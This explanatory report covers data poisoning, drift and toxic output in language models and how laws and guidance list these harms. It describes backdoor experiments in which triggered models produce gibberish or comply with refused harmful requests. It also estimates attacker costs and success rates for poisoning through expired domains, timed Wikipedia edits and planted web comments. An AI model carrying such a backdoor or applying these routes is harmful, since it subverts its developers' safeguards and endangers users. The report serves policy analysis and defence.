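# Data poisoning, data drift and toxic outputs in large language models: how the harms that regulators list arise, and how good the evidence is

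## What a reader needs to know before judging a list of AI harms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its answers come from training rather than being programmed by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model's predictions more closely match a very large collection of example text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been trained further and combined with ordinary software.

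Legislators, regulators and security agencies have drawn up lists of what can go wrong with such systems. These lists often group data poisoning, data drift and toxic output together, though they are different kinds of things. Poisoning is something an attacker does, drift is a change in the world, and toxicity is a property of a piece of text. They also arise at different stages of a model's development and use, so it helps to understand those stages first.

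### From web page to chatbot

Developers rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model family there. The larger model has 32 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems, but the stages follow the usual order.

In the first stage, collection, the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages in bulk. Automatic rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Other software then sorted these by topic and scored their quality, and the team dropped weak material and repeated the best up to seven times. At this scale, software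 makes nearly every decision about what to include. The first filter might remove a planted page, or the page might score well and enter training several times.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict this text. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters came from web pages, and most of the rest came from academic papers and computer code. The model then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, which were chosen more carefully and included a large share of mathematics, code and worked questions. More than half of those tokens came from sources that the team labels synthetic. Developers call this stage midtraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.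 Each phase typically uses less data than the one before.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In Olmo 3, the model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then tries out its own answers and receives a reward for good ones (reinforcement learning). Developers also use post-training to curb harmful output, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by NIST, the US standards institute.

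The model then goes into use, often at a different company from the one that trained it. The operator begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language. Many products also fetch web pages or stored documents when a user asks a question and add them to what the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues note that many attacks exploit the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a fetched page can act as a command. Fetching text doesn't change the model's weights, which change only when someone trains the model again. However, operators log conversations and collect users' ratings, and some of this data can end up in the next round of training.

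### An attack, a change and a property

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that a model will learn from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A web page full of honest mistakes may do just as much damage, but it doesn't count as poisoning because nobody intended to influence the model.

The type of data poisoning that gets the most attention is the backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models that wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. In another experiment, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

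Planting a page that a chatbot will find through search is retrieval manipulation, which differs from data poisoning. The two can look the same to the user, but retrieval manipulation leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect can end when the page drops out of the search results.

Data drift, or distribution shift, is a difference that develops over time between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. For example, the web pages used to train Olmo 3 stop at the end of 2024, so they don't reflect later changes in laws, prices and slang. A system can also cause its own drift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of film recommendations that change what viewers like, and so change the data the recommender later receives. They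 read the EU's AI Act as covering unintentional causes under "robustness" and deliberate ones under "cybersecurity".

Data drift and data poisoning are harder to tell apart in practice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, gives a weak rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely an attack. But one of the guidance's own examples of drift is sudden, a data feed whose units switch from miles to kilometres. And an attack that plants a well-made backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

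Toxic output is generated text that is hateful, threatening, abusive or sexually degrading, or that encourages harm. Unlike "data poisoning" and "data drift", the term doesn't specify a cause, so a reader can call a sentence toxic without knowing where it came from. People disagree about which sentences qualify, so each test of toxicity needs its own definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions hate speech and stereotyping as examples of contested concepts.

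Set against the stages, the three look like this:

| Stage | Data poisoning | Data drift | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering | An attacker plants or alters pages | The data acquires an end date | Abusive pages slip past the filters |
| Pretraining | The model learns the planted pattern | – | The model learns to continue abusive text |
| Post-training | An attacker supplies bad examples or ratings | – | Training reduces it, or fails to |
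| Deployment | Planted pages can act through search, which is retrieval manipulation | Questions and facts move away from the training data | The text appears, sometimes because a user, a system prompt or a fetched page called for it |
| Logging and updates | Planted feedback can enter the next round | Logs can reveal it, and retraining can narrow the gap | Logs and complaints can reveal it |

Data poisoning and data drift can both lead to toxic outputs. Poisoned training data may plant a backdoor that makes the model produce abusive text when triggered. Drift may let abuse through, for instance when a new insult spreads that isn't on any filter's list. Most toxic output can be explained without either, since the web text that models learn from contains plenty of abuse and users ask for it.

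Data poisoning, data drift and toxic outputs each require a further step before they harm anyone. A threat that a model writes during a developer's test reaches nobody, but the same threat could harm a frightened teenager who is talking to the model. A poisoned model does no damage if nobody types its trigger, and an out-of-date answer about a drug dose hurts someone only if someone follows it.

### Five questions for an entry

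The evidence behind such lists is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds robust empirical evidence for some risks, while others rest on modelling, theory and laboratory studies. Five questions help a reader judge an entry. The example below shows what an answer to each would have to contain for an entry that reads only "the model may be poisoned".

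1. Has anyone shown the mechanism? The answer has to name a training stage, a number of planted examples and a resulting behaviour, and it has to compare the poisoned model with one that went through the same training without the plants. Otherwise the behaviour might have been there anyway.

2. Does it hold at realistic scale? This covers the size of the model, the amount of clean data around the poison, and whatever training comes afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they trained from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of data. The Olmo 3 mix is more than twenty times that. They also say plainly that they have not shown a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, which commercial chatbots go through. The attacker's access counts here too, because in the experiment the researchers put the documents in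 themselves.

3. Has it happened outside the laboratory? A good answer names a model in public use and supplies evidence that somebody placed the text on purpose, that the text went into training, and that the behaviour comes from it. The middle link is the easiest to skip. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may simply have found the page through search.

4. Has anyone measured harm to people? That means how many people, what happened to them, and some idea of what would have happened without the poisoning. Gibberish on a trigger is a success for the attacker and mostly a nuisance for the user. Insecure code from a programming assistant could cost a good deal more. Vassilev and colleagues adopt a definition of risk that combines the threat with the severity of the outcome, and "may be poisoned" is silent on severity.

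5. Does any control demonstrably work? The answer should describe a trial of the same attack with and without the control, and say how much good data the control throws away. It should also say which route the control covers. NSA recommends cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. These catch a file that someone swapped after the dataset's curator had listed it. For pages fresh from the open web there is no trusted original to compare with, as the same guidance concedes, so a developer who checks every hash may still take in a page that was malicious from the start.

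Strong evidence on one of these questions doesn't imply strong evidence on the others. A listed harm can have excellent experiments behind it but no evidence on the fourth question, and a real incident can occur before anyone has a good explanation of its mechanism.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Research on poisoning often reports an attack success rate, the share of trials in which a poisoned model does what the attacker intended. This rate bears on the first question but isn't enough to answer it. For example, suppose a backdoor should make a model switch from English to German when a trigger appears. A broken model that always writes German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues, who tested a backdoor of this kind, therefore also report how often the model stays in English when there is no trigger and when a phrase merely resembles the trigger.

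The same name serves in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and there researchers have looked closely at what the number means. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed. The older one had a single try. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

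$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

So a gap like the one between 89% and 31% can come largely from the counting.

A person, or more often another model, also has to judge which responses count as successful attacks. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give in to half of the attacks, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It still reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and one set of English prompts, but even one such reversal makes a success rate hard to interpret without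 knowing the judge and cutoff.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate always depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, as well as on the model. The rate can be applied to real use only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs resemble real ones, and there is some reason to think that good behaviour extends beyond the test items.

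Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean test result favours the safer of two possible harm rates. Suppose a model does harm on either 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, and a test of 520 prompts finds no harm. That result shifts the odds towards the safer rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If a model with a backdoor answers like an unpoisoned one whenever the trigger is absent, a clean result on ordinary prompts does not shift the odds between the two at all, however many prompts the tester runs.

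Even a perfectly measured success rate for a backdoor attack is not enough to estimate how many people the attack would harm. The expected number also depends on the chance that an attacker's text reaches the training set, the chance that the backdoor survives post-training, the number of times the trigger appears in real use, and the chance that the output then hurts someone. All of these would have to be multiplied by the success rate, and a 95% success rate in an experiment doesn't show whether they are large or close to zero.

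## Reading the lists: what laws, bills and official guidance name

Official documents on AI differ widely in legal weight. A law binds the people it covers, but a bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it. Guidance only makes recommendations. A technical standard is usually voluntary, although a regulator can use it when deciding which products to allow.

Where a harm appears in a document also matters. "Data poisoning" can appear in a definition, in a government office's list of tasks, or in a duty placed on companies. Companies are required to act on it only in the last case.

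No law described below imposes a single duty covering poisoning, drift and toxic output. Poisoning appears in most of the documents. Drift appears mainly in guidance, and toxic output mainly in documents about content rather than security.

### Guidance and voluntary frameworks

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners covers two of the three harms in depth. Its three areas of risk are the data supply chain, maliciously modified ("poisoned") data, and data drift. NSA's American partners were the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is written for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

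The guidance divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and marks which risks apply to each. Supply chain risk applies to all six. Data poisoning applies from the second stage, data collection, onwards, and drift applies only to the last two, when the system is in use. The guidance doesn't cover toxic output. Its recommendations include digital signatures on datasets and regular retraining, but they are not binding.

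The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, also groups data poisoning with data drift. Under the code, operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time, and it lists both as possible causes. The grouping is sensible because the two can be hard to tell apart. The code deals with security, so it isn't intended to govern abusive text.

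NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is broader. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI risk management framework. Its twelve headings include false statements made with confidence, data privacy, environmental impact and intellectual property. Toxic output falls under two headings, one for dangerous, violent or hateful content and the other for obscene, degrading or abusive content. Poisoning comes under information security, and drift has no heading of its own. The profile suggests actions under each heading, all of them voluntary.

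In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. The request is relevant to some of the profile's headings, such as environmental impact, but not to poisoning or drift.

NIST's other relevant document is Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2e2025, which replaced an edition from January 2024. It defines terms but imposes no duties, and it does not cover drift, which is not an attack. It could still become legally important, because one of the bills before Congress refers to it by number.

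### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires certain AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning.

The fourth paragraph covers failures that can happen without an attacker. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies within the system and its operating environment. If a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, which the Act calls feedback loops. The article doesn't deal with toxic text. It also doesn't use the word "drift", though a changing environment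 fits the general duty of resilience.

These duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use that can make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. A tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants is normally high-risk, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it runs on the same model. A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models, requires developers of the most capable ones to assess serious risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't mention poisoning. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

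The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the Annex III areas, without changing the duties themselves. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, they start to apply in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, likewise describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028. Older articles that give August 2026 as the deadline for Article 15 are therefore out of date.

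The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. Once the EU formally cites a finished standard of this kind, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the matching legal duty. Until then, a company must decide for itself what "where appropriate" means, and a regulator may later disagree.

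### China's standard and its pass marks

China regulates toxic output much more directly, as part of its wider control of content. Under rules from 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set out what such an assessment should check. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, but a company that wants to register has strong reasons to follow it.

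TC260-003 lists 31 content risks in five groups. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or sex. Another group includes ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as subversion of state power and harm to the national image. Other groups cover commercial misconduct, such as revealing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The list combines most of what researchers call toxic output with political speech that other countries protect, and a single pass rate for the whole list doesn't separate the two.

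To pass, a company must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of the 31 risks. It must also run an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, with at least 98% of the items checked free of those risks. To test outputs, the company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, which prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

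A mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in a test of 1,000. It also says little about rarer failures in a service that answers millions of questions a day. The check on training data would be even weaker as a defence against poisoning, which isn't its purpose. Suppose that 250 planted documents, the number Souly and colleagues used, were hidden among the 9.7 billion documents that remained after the Olmo 3 team removed duplicates. The expected number of planted documents in a random sample of 4,000 would be

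$$4{,}000 \times \frac{250}{9.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0001.$$

The chance that the human checkers would see even one is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

### Bills before the US Congress

Four texts from the 119th Congress, all from 2026, show how differently American legislators handle the same concern. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that both chambers haven't passed by then lapses.

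The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, contains the heaviest duty on poisoning. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Companies that supply the most significant AI models to the Department of Defense would be required by contract to report certain incidents within 72 hours of discovery, including poisoning or tampering with training data, document stores or system prompts. The bill doesn't mention drift or toxic output, but it would require continuous monitoring of the military's most consequential AI systems after deployment, which could reveal drift, and fallback procedures for when a system degrades.

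Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a "security vulnerability" as a weakness that an outsider could exploit to subvert an AI system, and data poisoning is the first technique it lists. The definition also covers the attacks catalogued by Vassilev and colleagues or in a "successor publication", so NIST could extend it by publishing a new version of the catalogue, without another vote in Congress.

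The bill's duties on poisoning are light. NIST would set up a channel for companies, researchers and others to report security and safety incidents voluntarily. The bill's strict duty concerns access to frontier models, meaning those whose abilities could pose a serious national risk. A developer would have to give NSA access to such a model at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

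The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released it on 4 June to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft mentions data poisoning in the tasks of a federal AI centre, which would publish tools and voluntary guidelines to help people who run training systems find and reduce such attacks, including those a foreign competitor might exploit. That passage places no requirements on developers. The draft's obligations for them, which include published safety plans and outside audits, concern "catastrophic risk".

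The same centre has a bill of its own, H.R. 9363. The substitute text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 22 June, lists seven threats for the centre to work on:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model
- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, which means copying a model by questioning it
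- jailbreaks
- supply chain attacks

Poisoning could fall under tampering or the supply chain, but the text doesn't name poisoning, drift or toxic output. It gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules.

H.R. 9363 has gone further than most bills. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Nearly three months later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

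### California's choice of catastrophic risk

California took another route with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law starts from the size of the harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

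- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition doesn't mention data poisoning, drift or toxic output. It depends on the outcome, whatever the cause, so a poisoned model that carried out a devastating cyberattack would meet it. Toxic output almost never qualifies. If a chatbot encouraged one person after another to self-harm, each conversation would probably be a separate incident, far below the threshold.

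California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The U.S. House of Representatives draft uses nearly the same definition. It would also replace state laws on AI model development, possibly including California's, with federal rules.

### The documents side by side

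| Document | What it names | What it asks for | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, AI data security guidance | Supply chain, poisoned data, drift | Recommended practices for organisations using AI | None |
| UK AI cyber security code | Poisoning and drift | Security practices, including log analysis | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Twelve risks, including hateful and abusive content; poisoning under security | Suggested actions | Voluntary |
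| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Attacks, including poisoning | Nothing; it supplies definitions | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Data and model poisoning, feedback loops | Resilience and technical measures in high-risk systems | Law; applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 and its 2024 forerunner | Content risks, 31 in the forerunner, including most toxic output | Checks of training data and outputs, with pass marks | Recommended standard that supports compulsory registration |
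| U.S. Senate, S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Poisoning and tampering | Report within 72 hours, for defence contractors | Bill |
| U.S. Senate, Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Poisoning, within a definition | Voluntary incident reports | Bill |
| U.S. House of Representatives, Great American AI Act | Poisoning, among a federal centre's tasks | Voluntary guidelines on poisoning | Discussion draft |
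| House Science Committee, H.R. 9363 | Seven threats; none of the three harms by name | Research and evaluation by a federal centre | Bill approved in committee |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; none of the three harms | Published safety plan, incident reports | Law since 1 January 2026 |

### One clause taken apart

The poisoning clause in Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill is a good one to practise on because it is specific by the standards of such lists. Section 2(5)(D) covers the "poisoning, corruption, manipulation, or unauthorized alteration" of nine targets, which makes 36 combinations. The targets include training data, the document collections that a model searches, system prompts, safety filters and saved copies of the model. It helps to look separately for the cause, the failure, the harm and the duty in the clause.

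The cause is some kind of interference, but the bill doesn't define any of the four terms or mention intent, which separates an attack from an accident. "Poisoning" suggests an attacker, while "corruption" can happen when a disk fails. "Unauthorized" may apply only to "alteration", in which case a contractor's own clumsy edit of a system prompt might count as "manipulation".

Under the poisoning clause, tampering with the data is a reportable incident whether or not the model then behaves differently. Neighbouring clauses set thresholds that this one lacks. A compromise of the supply chain counts only if it "could reasonably affect" the security or reliability of what the Department receives, and a vulnerability must be "material".

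It also does not name a harm. Harm comes up only after the duty to report has begun, when the contractor's report must assess the actual or potential impact on the Department's missions, users and systems, as far as the contractor knows it.

The reporting duty is the clearest part. The contractor must report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within 72 hours, and the Department then has seven days to notify the House and Senate armed services committees.

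It isn't clear how the clause applies to some real systems. A developer that filters billions of web pages continually discards spam and manipulated text. If a planted page counts as "training data" even when the filter removes it, the developer could have to send the Department reports continually. It is also unclear whether the open web, which a chatbot searches, is a retrieval corpus, as a contractor's own document store plainly is.

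Backdoors fall under the next clause, which sets a deadline of seven days instead of three. A contractor that finds a backdoor might not know for weeks whether it came from poisoned data, and therefore which deadline applied.

The bill leaves such questions to official guidance, which is due within 90 days of the bill becoming law and should include examples of reportable incidents. New contracts must contain the reporting clause after 30 days, so a contractor could be bound by it for up to two months without any guidance on what it means.

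A narrower clause might cover only deliberate changes that measurably alter how a model behaves. That would remove most of the trivial reports, but it would also let a contractor stay silent about planted data whose effect it hadn't tested, which is a good reason for the broad version. The drafters could keep the clause broad and still say whether accidents and filtered pages count.

### The dispute over listing harms

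The best argument for naming such harms in law is that if a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, a law that applies only after an injury comes too late. The same reasoning applies to drift, and for health care, NSA and its partners recommend continuous monitoring so that operators catch drift before it affects patients. A list also helps buyers who know little about machine learning. A hospital can ask its supplier what it has done about poisoning, and the guidance advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material.

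Reporting duties could also reveal how often anyone tampers with training data. Outsiders have little chance of learning this otherwise, because usually only the developer can inspect the data. Of the two Senate bills, Gillibrand's would make reports compulsory but send them to the Department of Defense and Congress, with protection for secrets. Warner's provides for a publicly accessible database, but reporting would be voluntary, so a company could leave out an embarrassing incident.

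Critics object that the lists mix unlike things, and the documents bear this out. The NSA guidance puts missing dataset descriptions, statistical bias and accidental duplicates under the heading of maliciously modified data, though all three can happen without malice. Its supply chain chapter consists largely of ways to poison a dataset, so two of its three areas overlap. H.R. 9363 lists jailbreaks, which a user types into a finished product, alongside malicious code in a model file. Different people in a company would deal with these problems, using different tools, so a single policy for the whole list would probably not address any of them properly.

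Another complaint, which is partly fair, is that the lists carry over concerns from older kinds of machine learning. The guidance illustrates drift with antivirus software that encounters a new type of malware, and with a security system that makes errors after a company merger. The purchasable web datasets it names as examples, LAION-2B and COYO-700M, pair images with captions. The AI Act's rule on feedback loops addresses systems that continue to learn after release, but a typical chatbot's weights stay fixed until its developer trains it again. A listing based on other systems is therefore weak evidence for a claim about chatbots, although drift and feedback may still cause harm in language models.

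Others worry that the rules are too burdensome. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. Raposo argues that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Postponing the duties doesn't resolve the objection that they are too heavy. Funding is a similar problem for public bodies. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the federal centre, but Roll Call reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this insufficient for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

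Some legislators want to focus on the largest dangers. In July 2026, Obernolte and colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers of the most advanced models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, says it was drawn from the Great American AI Act. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends the focus on a handful of companies and argues that not every developer needs the same rules.

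This approach avoids long lists but, as in California, it excludes harms that reach people one at a time, however many people they reach in total. A legislature that cares about both kinds of harm needs a threshold for catastrophes and a different approach for everyday failures.

Whether that "something else" should be a list depends on whether anyone can check compliance. China's pass marks show that a legislator or regulator can set a numerical limit on toxic output, even if people disagree about what belongs on the list. Compliance is harder to check for poisoning. NSA and its partners concede that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data at the scale of the web, and they call the work a best-effort endeavour. An inspector therefore can't readily verify that a developer has prevented poisoning, but can verify whether it kept records of where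 its data came from, tested for known attacks and reported what it found. On present evidence, those duties are easier to enforce than a duty to prevent poisoning.

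## Estimating whether planted text can reach a training set

Most experiments on data poisoning begin with the poison already in the training set, because the researchers put it there. An outsider has to get it past somebody else's website, crawler and filters first. There are several ways to try:

- buying an expired web domain that a dataset still points to
- editing a public site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it
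- posting comments on other people's pages
- publishing pages or code and waiting for a crawler to collect them
- supplying a developer with a ready-made dataset, a model or human-written examples

Supplying material directly is the shortest route. A developer who downloads a finished dataset takes in whatever its maker included, and the NSA warns that a compromised model can also compromise other models built on it. A contractor who writes example answers for post-training may need to plant less text, because that stage uses far less than pretraining and the examples don't have to get through a web crawl. Outsiders can't easily estimate how likely this is, because it depends on whom the company hires and how it checks their work. The web routes are easier to study because Common Crawl's archive and several sets of filters are public.

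### Expired domains and timed edits

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, because their makers can't store or legally distribute the files themselves. Each user downloads the files from those addresses. If the owner of a domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this risk for ten image datasets, most of them with captions. About $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. The researchers bought a few of these domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

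The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. In one dataset, they found only one domain whose owner and images had both changed, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample from LAION-400M.

Dataset makers have since partly fixed this problem. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to check the hashes. *DataComp* (2023), which describes a later collection, lists such a hash as a safeguard against poisoning. The hash is useful because users of that collection still have to download every image from the web, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains. But three other datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

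Checking hashes can reject harmless images, because a hash changes even when a website only resizes a picture. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though nearly all of them were probably harmless.

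These costs and percentages describe image collections in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the text that a chatbot learns from today. Expired domains still cause trouble elsewhere. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes a software repository where anyone who buys an expired domain can publish new versions of the trusted packages tied to it.

The second attack that Carlini and colleagues studied plants text in Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia rather than on the live site. A malicious edit present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Wikipedia made these copies on a predictable schedule. From records of past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious text into 6.5% of English articles.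 For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

The researchers didn't edit any articles, and they say that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. The figure is best read as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article would succeed. The NSA's guidance repeats it, without the caveat, as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the copying.

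An edit that follows Wikipedia's rules doesn't need careful timing, because editors have no reason to remove it. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 such edits by volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. It is debatable whether these edits count as poisoning, since they are factual.

### From a comment box to a training set

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied public comments, which can put text on ordinary websites of every kind. They divided the path from comment to training set into stages and measured how much planted text got through each one.

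The researchers started with 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the stored copies, they replaced existing comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the software that prepared data for Olmo 3. They didn't post anything on the sites themselves.

The first program extracts readable text from a page and discards menus and other clutter. The planted comment survived this in 71.9% of cases. Olmo 3's simple rules, English filter and quality filter then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% altogether. Starting from 100,000 pages, the numbers fall like this:

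| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | – | 100,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

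$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would have to try roughly

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}.$$

Most of those 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker would skip them and plant a comment on only 3.4%, about 6,300. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, excluding those that need a login. If 3.4% of 3 billion pages have comments, Common Crawl adds about 100 million pages with comments each month.

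As Graf and colleagues point out, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But to reach that percentage, an attacker would have to try every page in the archive, which would mean leaving about 100 million comments for a single month's crawl. The estimate of 190,000 pages is more useful because it describes something that one determined person with automated software might attempt.

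The number 250 comes from an experiment in which Souly and colleagues wrote whole documents. A planted comment is a few dozen words at the bottom of somebody else's page, so it may not have the same effect on a model.

### How far the estimate can move

Since the factors multiply, making any one of them ten times smaller makes the final probability ten times smaller too. The number of pages rises from 190,000 to 1.9 million. The effect on the attacker's workload depends on which factor shrinks:

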